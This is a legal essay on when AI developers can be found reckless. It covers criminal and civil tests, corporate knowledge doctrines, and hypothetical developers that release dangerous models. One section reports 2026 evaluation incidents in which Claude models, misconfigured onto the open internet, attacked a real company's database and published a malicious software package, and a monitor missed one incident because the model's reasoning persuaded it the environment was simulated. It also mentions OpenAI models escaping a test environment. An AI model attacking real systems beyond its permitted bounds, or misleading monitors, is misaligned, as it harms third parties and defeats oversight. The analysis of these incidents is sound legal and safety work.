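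Souter did not think this would let officials ignore obvious dangers. If a risk was obvious, jurors may infer that the official noticed it, although the official can try to persuade them otherwise. An official who strongly suspects a danger also cannot escape liability by refusing to confirm it. In one of Souter's examples, an official knows that staff are giving prisoners flu shots with a single needle. He strongly suspects that a subordinate wants to explain how this spreads disease, and he refuses to listen. Company A's managers did something similar when they canceled the evaluation.

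Under *Farmer*, officials can also be reckless without being able to predict who will attack whom. Souter cited the manslaughter conviction of a nightclub owner who had failed to protect his patrons from fire, even though the owner could not have known who would light the match that started it. A developer likewise does not need to foresee which user will misuse its model.

England used a harsher test for about twenty years. In 1981 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held in *Caldwell* that people were reckless if they created an obvious risk and gave no thought to it. The Lords abandoned this rule in 2003 in *R v G*. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that the defendants, boys aged 11 and 12, had set fire to some newspapers in the yard behind a shop. They expected the fire to burn itself out, but it spread and did about £1 million of damage.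 Lord Bingham thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict people because somebody else would have noticed the danger. According to the High Court of Australia, he answered the worry that guilty people would go free by saying he did not expect anyone to be acquitted under the new test whom public policy required courts to convict.

Under the current English test, a defendant is reckless if they were aware of a risk and taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances they knew about. The test sets no minimum degree of risk.

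In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the subjective test to threats. Prosecutors must show that a speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that reckless defendants "have consciously accepted a substantial risk of inflicting serious harm".

In civil cases, courts usually apply an objective test, so missing an obvious danger can also be reckless. In *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court described civil recklessness as running an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". The Court drew on section 500 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of tort law that the American Law Institute published in the 1960s. Section 500 applies to people who know, or have reason to know, facts that would alert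 a reasonable person to the danger. It requires a substantially greater risk than negligence does.

The *Restatement (Third)* revised this definition in 2010. Under its section 2, a person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same situation. The burden of the precaution must also be so slight, compared with the risk, that failing to take it demonstrates indifference. This second requirement is well suited to judging AI developers because it focuses the inquiry on the particular safeguard that a company left out.

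Not all courts follow these definitions closely. Rapp argues in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that judges have never interpreted the key elements of the Restatement's definition consistently. In *Slade v. Board of School Directors* (2012), a case about a boy who drowned on a school trip, the federal appeals court offered a simpler version. Under criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk to someone else and fail to avert it although they easily could. In civil cases, it is enough that the risk is obvious, as long as it is also serious and easily avoidable. Federal judges have had trouble even with the subjective test. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, had to convene its full court to settle how *Farmer* applies, after its panels had disagreed for nearly three decades.

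### Dolus eventualis: accepting a foreseen harm

Civil-law countries, whose legal systems rest on comprehensive codes, mostly have no exact equivalent of recklessness. In Germany and Italy, a person who foresees a possible harm and goes ahead anyway has *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention, if they accept that the harm may happen. If they genuinely trust that it won't, they are only consciously negligent.

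A German case from 1955 shows the difference. Two men planned to rob an acquaintance and considered choking him unconscious with a leather strap. They rejected the idea because it might kill him, and took a sandbag instead. When the sandbag failed, they used the strap and he died. They would have preferred him to live, but the Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions because they had resigned themselves to his death to get what they wanted.

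An Italian case is closer to the position of an AI developer. In December 2007, a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steel plant in Turin killed seven workers. Harald Espenhahn, who ran the Italian subsidiary, had postponed spending on fire safety because the plant was due to close. The trial court convicted him of intentional homicide based on *dolus eventualis*. The appeals court reduced this to manslaughter. In 2014 Italy's highest court agreed that he had wrongly trusted that no such fire would happen and had not accepted the deaths.

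Company B's executives could make Espenhahn's argument, and it would probably help them more in Italy or Germany than in the United States. An executive who sees a substantial risk and hopes for the best is still reckless under the *Model Penal Code*. But losing the argument has worse consequences in a civil-law country, because *dolus eventualis* can support a conviction for murder.

| Test | What the person must have noticed | What else the test requires |
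|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code* | A substantial risk | No adequate justification, and a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct |
| *R v G* (England) | A risk of any degree | Taking the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances the person knew |
| *Restatement (Second)* § 500 | Not necessarily anything, if the person had reason to know of the danger | A risk substantially greater than negligence requires |
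| *Restatement (Third)* § 2 | The risk, or facts that make it obvious | A precaution so cheap that omitting it demonstrates indifference |
| *Dolus eventualis* | That the harm may happen | Accepting that outcome |

### A small chance of many deaths

Suppose Company B's executives believe that releasing the model without stronger safeguards creates a 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is ten, but the executives could argue that a 0.1% chance is too small to be a substantial risk.

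Courts have held that a person can be reckless even if harm was unlikely. In *People v. Hall* (2000), two lower courts threw out a charge of reckless manslaughter against a skier who had killed a stranger in a collision, because his skiing was not "likely" to cause a death. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts must weigh both how likely the harm was and how serious it would be. In the case of a man whose brother died playing Russian roulette with a shotgun, a Maryland appeals court found that a person can disregard a substantial risk even if harm is "improbable", as *Minor v. State* recounts. Australian judges have refused to draw a line at 50% or to treat probability as a matter of percentages, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness*.

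The required probability falls further when the conduct has no redeeming social value. In its guide to the federal criminal code, the Australian Attorney-General's Department reports the view that any risk above a "bare logical possibility" is substantial for such conduct. Australia's highest court has contrasted driving a car, which is useful, with stabbing a horse with a hay fork, which is not. Releasing an AI model is much more like driving, so Company B's executives could argue that a substantial risk must be more than that. But one chance in a thousand of a massacre is arguably well above a bare possibility.

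These decisions mostly concern danger to one person or a few people, at risks far higher than one in a thousand, so a court that applied them to Company B would be extending them. The relevant probability is the 0.1% chance that anybody dies, because homicide offenses require the death of a person, regardless of who it is. The executives would therefore have a weak argument if they pointed out that the average American's share of the risk is only about one in 34 million, roughly the danger of dying on a drive of two or three miles.

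The number of expected deaths does not by itself settle whether a company is reckless, however. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. A company that sells a million cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, can expect about 140 deaths a year in crashes involving them. Nobody calls the company reckless for selling cars with good brakes and airbags. It would be reckless if it knew the brakes sometimes failed and left out a cheap part that would prevent the failures. The number of expected deaths matters mainly relative to the cost of reducing it.

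In *R v Zora* (2020), a case about bail conditions, the Supreme Court of Canada listed the relevant considerations: the extent of the risk, the nature of the harm, the social value of taking the risk, and how easily the person could have avoided it. Invented figures show how these might apply to Company B.

| Choice | Delay | Chance of an attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model as it is | None | 0.1% | 10 |
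| Add classifiers that block weapons requests | Two weeks | 0.03% | 3 |
| Also vet users who want help with advanced biology, and expand monitoring | Three months | 0.01% | 1 |

Waiting two weeks for the classifiers prevents seven expected deaths. Even if the model will help doctors and scientists save thousands of lives, as the executives might argue, it will save almost all of those lives if it comes out two weeks later. The classifiers' drawbacks are the benefits the public loses during the delay and the value of any legitimate requests they wrongly block. Skipping the classifiers would be justified only if these losses outweighed the seven expected deaths.

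The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so preventing seven deaths is worth about $90 million. A large developer could lose more revenue than that in two weeks, but lost revenue overstates the loss to society because some customers will buy later and others will go to a competitor. The rest of the three-month plan is harder to judge because it adds about ten weeks of delay to prevent two more expected deaths, and a medically valuable model might save that many people in that time.

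Counting expected deaths also makes a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 people no worse than the certain loss of ten. Many people disagree. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin flips. In the first, a player wins 10 or loses 1, and in the second, a player wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but most people would find the second far more frightening. A juror who gives extra weight to catastrophes would demand safeguards that expected deaths alone would not justify, and a legal test that refers to the "magnitude" of harm seems to allow this.

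The calculation assumes everyone accepts the 0.1% figure. If the executives thought the chance was one in a million while independent experts thought it was one in a hundred, a court would have to decide whose estimate matters. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (Johnson, 2011) defends American courts that treat the objective probability of harm as a question for the jury, although some theorists doubt that such probabilities should determine whether conduct is lawful. Australia's federal code asks whether a reasonable observer would have considered the risk substantial. Both approaches still require awareness of the risk. Executives who honestly believed the risk was negligible would have a good defense under *Farmer*, because they never concluded that it was substantial.

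### Company B and two variants

Company B's executives will struggle to make that defense believable. They discussed the result, which called for stronger safeguards under the safety framework they had set in advance. A prosecutor would still need evidence that they understood what the result meant, and would naturally look for it in their messages and meeting notes.

The other elements depend on facts the basic case doesn't specify. If the missing safeguards were classifiers that the company could have added in two weeks, the risk looks unjustifiable, and omitting them looks like a gross deviation. Violating the company's own framework doesn't prove this on its own, because a cautious company might set its threshold unusually low. If the framework had required a year of research with little prospect of success, releasing the model with the best existing safeguards could be reasonable. But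 Company B added no safeguards and, as far as the facts show, had no reason to doubt the result, so a jury could readily find it reckless.

Suppose that Company B added the classifiers but skipped the vetting and extra monitoring that its framework also required. Under *Farmer*, officials who respond reasonably to a known risk are not liable even if the harm happens. With the figures above, the classifiers remove 70% of the risk, and the company could make a serious argument that the remaining measures were not worth ten more weeks. That argument would fail if its red team had defeated the classifiers in an afternoon and told the executives, who would then know that the classifiers hardly reduced the risk. If the executives instead sincerely but carelessly believed that the classifiers worked, they would be negligent rather than reckless.

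In another variant, Company B releases the model without new safeguards because a rival has just released a similar one. Fear of losing customers is a weak justification, since almost any company could use it to excuse almost any risk. The executives have a better argument if the rival's model is equally capable and equally unprotected, because anyone who wants help with a weapon can already get it. The relevant risk is then the amount Company B's release adds, which AI companies call the marginal risk. If the rival's model alone creates a 0.1% chance of an attack and both models together create a 0.11% chance, Company B has added one expected death rather than ten.

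This argument depends on details that executives in a hurry may not check. If the rival's model has good safeguards, attackers will turn to Company B's unprotected one, and the added risk is close to the full 0.1%. The rival might also fix its model next week, leaving Company B's as the only easy option. If both companies release on the same day, each can say that its model adds little risk beyond the other's. Tort law has long rejected a similar excuse. When two people set fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable if each fire was big enough to destroy the house alone.

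OpenAI anticipated this situation in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Executives who followed these steps honestly would be in a much better position than Company B's, even if a jury later disagreed with their judgment.

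Company B cannot rely on the broader version of the marginal-risk defense, that dangerous information is already in textbooks and on the internet. Its evaluation compared the model with internet search, so the company had already measured what the model added to public information.

### Uncertain science, large benefits and common practice

The risk from releasing a model can be substantial even when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, which is often the case. Suppose half of the experts put the chance of the attack at 0.001% and half put it at 1%, and the executives have no reason to trust one group over the other. The average is about 0.5%, which implies 50 expected deaths, five times as many as in the original example. Executives who know that credible experts accept the higher figure are aware of a substantial risk, even if they hope the other experts are right.

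Uncertainty helps a developer more on the question of gross deviation. If competent evaluators disagree about whether a result shows real danger, a developer that chooses one reasonable interpretation has not obviously departed from how law-abiding people behave. *Safeco* offers some support. The insurer had misread a federal credit-reporting law and failed to send notices the law required. The Court found no recklessness because the text was unclear, no appeals court or agency had given authoritative guidance, and the insurer's interpretation was reasonable. It added that evidence of bad faith would not change the result in such a case. Because the insurer was uncertain about what the law required, this reasoning would be more useful to a developer facing an ambiguous new AI statute than to one that understood its duties but was uncertain whether people would die.

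*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap" that can arise when an AI agent commits a crime that neither its user nor its developer could foresee, and proposes strict liability for developers as part of the solution. Recklessness fills some of this gap, because a developer that knows its agent behaves unpredictably and gives it access to bank accounts anyway is aware of a risk, even if it cannot say what the agent will do. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) similarly argues that, under negligence law, a developer that releases a "volatile system without proper controls" probably remains responsible for the harm.

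A model's benefits count in assessing recklessness, which depends partly on whether the risk was justified. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes more account of benefits that go to people other than the developer, and recklessness shares this advantage. For a model on the company's own servers, safeguards usually sacrifice only a small part of those benefits. If the weights are published, however, users can remove the safeguards. The only effective precaution may then be to keep the weights private, which gives up everything that outside researchers and small companies would have gained from them. A developer that publishes weights therefore takes a risk that is harder to reduce, but it can also point to greater benefits to justify that risk.

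Following common practice often fails as a defense in tort law. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm off New Jersey because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Choi applies this rule to AI, so following industry standards is no excuse if the entire industry is too careless. But he also thinks courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree. A developer would then avoid liability if it followed any established school of thought.

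Common practice is a more useful defense against a charge of recklessness than against a claim of negligence. If nine of ten developers would have released the same model with the same safeguards, it is hard to call the decision a gross deviation, although the Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, not of a typical company. Common practice does not help Company B, because the developers that could not rule out this danger in 2025 added safeguards before release, while Company B had stronger evidence of danger and added none.

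### Why Company D is not reckless in criminal law

Nobody at Company D thought about biological weapons, so nobody consciously disregarded the risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, this is at most negligence. The result seems perverse because Company D's model is as dangerous as Company B's and has had less scrutiny. Lord Bingham would answer that criminal punishment for a serious offense requires a culpable state of mind, and that people who never noticed a danger did not choose to expose anyone to it.

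Prosecutors would challenge a company's claim that nobody there had thought of the danger. Other developers publish the results of testing their models for biological weapons capabilities, and the staff of a frontier developer probably read them. *Farmer* allows a jury to infer awareness from how well known the danger is, and a single message in which an engineer raised the subject would make the company's claim much harder to believe.

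Under the *Caldwell* rule, which applied in England before 2003, Company D would have been reckless because it gave no thought to an obvious risk. Canada has a separate offense of criminal negligence, which can still cover a person who gave no thought to an obvious and serious risk, if their conduct was a marked and substantial departure from that of a reasonably prudent person.

In an American civil case, section 500 of the *Restatement (Second)* would probably cover Company D, since it had reason to know facts that would have alerted any reasonable developer to the danger. Under the slightly more demanding *Restatement (Third)*, an injured person would have to show that somebody at the company knew facts that made the danger obvious, such as the model's high scores on biology problems. A finding of recklessness can expose a company to punitive damages.

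## Proving what a company knew

A company has no mind, so a court must decide whose knowledge counts as Company D's. One engineer might have seen the model's high scores in biology while a colleague in another department read about rivals' weapons tests, and the two might never have spoken. Legal systems differ on whether the company then knows what could be inferred from both facts together, even though neither employee inferred it.

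### One guilty employee

American federal courts start from *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, a company commits a crime if an employee, even a quite junior one, commits it while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved the rule for criminal cases in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar refiner.

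The rule is easy to apply to Companies A and B, where the people who read the warning also made the decision. It works badly when one employee acts and another has the relevant knowledge. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest, unaware that a colleague knows of one. Similarly, an AI developer could make a false statement without either employee lying if a policy officer honestly assured an agency that a model cannot help novices with pathogens, while a scientist who had never seen the statement knew that it can.

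### Adding up what employees know

The best-known attempt to close this gap is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough, a customer, handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount, but this bank reported none of McDonough's until a grand jury subpoenaed it. The trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would make poor internal communication a crime. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among departments and should not escape liability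 just because no single employee had all of it.

The offense also required willfulness. Jurors could find it in one employee's deliberate failure to file a report, or in the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge indifference, they were to consider how the bank informed staff of the law, checked their compliance and responded to information. Nyquist and colleagues think the conviction rested on one head teller, who a witness said knowingly skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury acquitted that head teller of aiding the bank's violations, and the appeals court also relied on the staff's failure to ask questions about a man they suspected of being a bookie.

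Critics fear that combining what different employees knew could make a company criminally liable for an innocent mistake. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, imagines a tax preparer who unknowingly files a false return while the one colleague who knew of the error is out sick. A court quoted in NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* warned that attributing every employee's knowledge to the company "would likely paralyze a corporation".

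The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) rejected the collective knowledge doctrine for the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false bills to the government. The contractor, SAIC, advised the nuclear regulator without disclosing business relationships that might bias its advice. The court threw out the verdict under the Act because jurors could have assembled SAIC's knowledge from employees who had never communicated with each other. Under the ruling, the government may still be able to show that a company was deliberately ignorant or reckless if the company's structure prevents it from learning the truth.

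*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis 2019) points out that *respondeat superior* gives companies a reason to keep employees from learning too much, since every well-informed employee makes a prosecution easier. Adding up what employees know reverses that incentive. Diamantis's own test considers, among other things, how peer companies would have handled the same information. Company D would do badly on this test, because other frontier developers respond to strong biology scores by testing for weapons capabilities.

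American prosecutors seldom win by adding up what different employees knew alone. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, a jury convicted the utility PG&E of what the U.S. Department of Justice called "multiple willful violations" of pipeline safety law. NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* attributes the verdict to collective knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues reply that the judge told jurors they could find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully. That instruction is strong evidence against the collective knowledge interpretation. In 2025, senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally charge a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. A prosecutor investigating an AI developer would therefore look first for one person who understood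 the danger and took part in the release.

### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

English courts traditionally used the identification doctrine, under which a company has the state of mind of the people who are its "directing mind and will", in practice usually the board. In 1971, Tesco escaped conviction after a shop charged a customer full price for washing powder it had advertised at a discount. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, who had failed to check the shelves, was a different person from the company.

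Parliament has replaced this approach with a broader one. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, an organization is guilty of any offense that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or deciding how to manage, all or a substantial part of the organization's activities. A 2023 law had applied the same test only to economic crimes, and Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported in May that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under that law. The firm also notes that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, and that it can be guilty even if the manager did not mean to benefit it.

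The executives of Company B would almost certainly be senior managers, and a head of safety testing with real influence over releases might be one too. But one senior manager must commit the whole offense. If the head of testing knows the result and the head of product approves the release without knowing it, the Act does not combine the first manager's knowledge with the second's approval. The Act also does not cover a decision made entirely in California unless the offense itself applies to conduct abroad.

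Canadian prosecutors can add together the conduct of several employees to prove a crime of negligence against a company, but they must also show that the responsible senior officer departed markedly from reasonable care.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Can a court combine several people's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* (US) | Any employee doing their job, partly to benefit the company | No |
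| *Bank of New England* | All employees, within the scope of their jobs | Yes for knowledge, but courts mostly refuse to do so for intent |
| *Science Applications* | Individual employees, although the company's structure can be evidence of deliberate ignorance or recklessness | No |
| *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK) | A senior manager | No |

### The duty of directors to stay informed

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires directors to make sure important information can reach them. This is called the Caremark duty, after *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it.

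The case against the ice cream maker Blue Bell illustrates the first kind of breach. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. A shareholder alleged that managers had received positive tests for the bacteria for years, while the board had no committee on food safety and no procedure for hearing about such results. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Dangerous capabilities are arguably as central to a frontier developer. If Company C's board never arranged to hear about serious misuse, its directors would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's.

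Caremark claims are hard to win because shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. Courts apply the duty more readily to breaking the law than to taking business risks, so directors could defend the release of a dangerous but lawful model as a business decision. Any money goes to the company, not to people the model has hurt. The duty still helps those people indirectly, because it gives boards a reason to ask for test results, and the minutes of those meetings show what directors heard. Perrier adds that a board has less excuse for not knowing a fact that a quick search would have revealed.

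### A contractor's report, a warning and an unread alert

If an outside red team finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, American courts will usually treat the company as knowing this once an employee responsible for the subject reads the red team's report. Before then, it depends on whether the red team is the company's agent. Agency law generally attributes to a company what its agents learn in carrying out their duties, but a laboratory that runs its own tests and merely sells the results may not be an agent. A manager who asks to hear the findings orally rather than in writing still learns them, and the request looks like concealment. Sending the report through lawyers may keep the document itself confidential, but it does not protect the underlying facts, so an opponent can still ask the scientists what they found.

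An ignored employee warning is stronger evidence, because at least two people knew of it. The employee's knowledge may count as the company's in a civil case. But in a criminal case, a scientist who objected and lost the argument has usually committed no offense, so the prosecutor has to build the case around the manager who received the warning and went ahead. The warning does not have to be correct to be useful, because the prosecutor can use it to show that the manager had heard about the danger and prove the danger itself with other evidence.

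Even the *Bank of New England* instruction would not cover an automated alert that nobody has read, because that instruction adds up only what employees know. The alert is still evidence of what the company could have known, and a court would want to know why nobody read it. If the company had simply never assigned anyone to read such alerts, as at Company C, the best argument is negligence, or the organizational indifference that the Boston jury considered. Elliott would ask whether the company had designed its procedures to take in the information that the law required it to act on.

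No frontier developer could have its staff read everything its systems record. When Anthropic searched its records in 2026 for cases of models reaching the internet during tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. An unread transcript therefore proves very little. A court would have to examine how the company chose what to screen and what its staff did with the results.

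A model's written reasoning may also describe a danger that no employee has noticed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that the law treats an AI system as property, without rights or duties. A company therefore does not acquire knowledge from a model as it would from an employee. They propose using a system's observable characteristics as evidence of the choices made by the people who built and deployed it. Under that approach, a transcript in which a model identifies a danger would help show what monitoring could have caught, but not that anyone at the company knew about it.

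### Thresholds, system cards and dates

Safety frameworks are unusually good evidence of what a company knew because companies write them before they know the test results. An executive who says a result seemed unimportant must explain why the company had earlier listed it as a reason for stronger safeguards. Edits to a framework can be just as useful. If a company raises a threshold a week after a model crosses it, the drafts and emails behind the change may show whether scientists had learned something that justified it or managers wanted to avoid the rule.

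System cards record what a company concluded, and their wording matters. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the card for its research agent, deep research, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, saying it had not determined whether the model needed them but could not rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability, while saying it lacked definitive evidence. These statements show awareness of a risk, which is relevant to recklessness. Anthropic's September 2026 finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background is closer to knowledge of the capability.

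The dates of safety tests can show whether the people who approved a release could have seen the results. OpenAI launched deep research on February 2, 2025, and published its system card on February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25 and published its model card on April 16. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card on August 20. A company may have run its tests before release even if it published the card afterward. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said soon after Grok 4's release that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, although it had not published the results. A plaintiff would therefore ask for the original test files. If these contain bad results from before the release, the company was probably aware of the danger. A company that ran the tests only after release may not have known the results, but it would have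 to justify releasing the model without them.

The time a company allows for testing can also help show what it knew. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that competition shortens adversarial testing, but it does not compare particular releases. The *Financial Times* made such a comparison in April 2025, when it reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had previously taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, so a short schedule is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger if testers told managers that they could not finish in the time allowed.

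A missing report is harder to interpret. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. That explanation is some evidence of how the company classified the model, but not of what staff knew about its dangers. If a company has publicly promised a report, failing to publish it may be evidence of a broken promise, but a court would need more evidence to infer that the company was hiding a bad result.

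### What staff say in public

After xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the decision "reckless" and a break with industry practice. His remark helps to show what other developers normally did, and that critics had raised the issue publicly while xAI could still respond. His use of the word "reckless" has no legal value in itself, because he worked for a competitor and had no inside knowledge of xAI's tests.

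Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril" from AI and several other crises. Sharma also wrote of having repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. A lawyer could use the letter to decide whom to question, but it doesn't identify any test that Anthropic ignored or any model that it should have held back. A resignation letter saying that the company launched a model two days after its red team broke the classifier would be far more damaging.

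American rules of evidence also treat statements by current and former employees differently. A plaintiff can usually use an employee's statement about their own work against the company if the employee made it while working there. If the person made the statement after leaving, they would generally have to testify, and the company's lawyers could then ask what they saw themselves and what they heard from colleagues.

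### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents show how hard it can be to establish what a company knew and when. In four sets of tests, the company asked Claude models to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, had built the exercises.

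Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real. A later search found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

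Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until July. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found the three incidents by July 24. The transcripts had contained evidence of the attacks for months, but Anthropic said no employee had recognized it. The company acknowledged that checking internet connections beforehand and monitoring logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. TechSpot quoted it as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". These admissions would help someone claiming negligence, but they do not show that anyone consciously disregarded the danger.

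Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' alignment, or how well their behavior matches what their developers intend. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. For instance, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for user credentials. But Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release tests of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

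A frontier developer that runs an attack exercise after these disclosures cannot plausibly claim that nobody had considered that a supposedly sealed environment might be open, or that a model might keep attacking despite signs that its target was real. Telling the model it is offline is plainly no substitute for checking the connection. Testers also have reason to doubt automated monitors that rely on a model's explanations. Anthropic found that one new type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

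Anthropic has the most specific knowledge. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 situation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic said it was unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior. But if one of the newer models attacked a real company in a similar test next year, Anthropic could hardly claim it didn't know about the behavior. A tester would still have a good defense against a charge of recklessness if it had carefully checked its network and missed an obscure fault, but a poor one if it had not checked.

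Anthropic has since added tests aimed at these behaviors, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes it made to its security. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use such improvements to prove fault for an earlier accident, because that would discourage companies from making them. But if there were a later accident, the improvements could help show what the company knew before it happened.

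### Knowing of a danger and knowing of a defect

Most AI companies have admitted knowing that AI can be dangerous. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is almost no evidence that any one of their models has a particular flaw. If such a general admission were enough to prove recklessness, every release by these companies would be equally suspect, however carefully they had tested the model.

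The General Motors ignition switch case shows the difference between having information on file and understanding it. By 2005, GM's engineers knew that a faulty switch could make some small cars stall while moving. They treated this as an inconvenience because they did not realize that the stall also disabled the airbags, according to a 2014 investigation by Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by the company. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 report, and GM had a copy in its files. When GM agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case, prosecutors accused it of concealing the deadly defect from about the spring of 2012, when they said some employees understood it, rather than from the day the trooper's report arrived.

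An AI developer might know generally that users sometimes get around safeguards, or specifically that a certain sequence of requests reliably produces instructions for growing a pathogen. The general knowledge may be enough for recklessness if the company also knows that the model has dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards fail often, because under *Farmer* a defendant need not foresee exactly how the harm will happen. Willful blindness requires a more definite fact. A plaintiff injured because of a particular flaw will also want to prove that the company knew of that flaw, since a company that knew only of other flaws might have been fixing them sensibly.

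This affects how much a system card can prove. Company B's evaluation identified the same capability that a user later exploited, so the result is closely connected to the harm. If the user had instead used the model to disable a water treatment plant and made people ill that way, the biology result would show that Company B was willing to ignore warnings, but not that it knew about this danger.

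### Candor as evidence of care

Developers can reply that careful companies publish the risks they find. This reply has merit because awareness is only one element of recklessness. When Anthropic explained why it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, for example, it acknowledged that the model might be dangerous. A prosecutor who quoted that admission but left out the safeguards would misdescribe the company's decision.

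Disclosing a risk cannot justify taking it, though. If Company B had published its alarming result on the day of release, the public and other developers could have prepared for the danger, and nobody could have accused the executives of hiding it, but they would still have released the model without the safeguards that their own framework required. Publication would also make it almost impossible for them to deny that they had understood the result. Companies may respond by writing less down, but an executive who says in court that the company weighed the risk carefully will need some record of it.

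## When users commit the harm: knowledge of misuse

A developer that knows people misuse its model is seldom an accomplice to what they do. In American law, a person who aids and abets a crime or tort shares responsibility for it, but usually only if they took some action to help and meant the wrongdoing to succeed. A hardware store owner who sells thousands of crowbars a year can be fairly sure that a burglar will buy one, but that doesn't make the owner an accomplice to the burglary. The U.S. Supreme Court has recently applied this principle to social media, guns and internet service.

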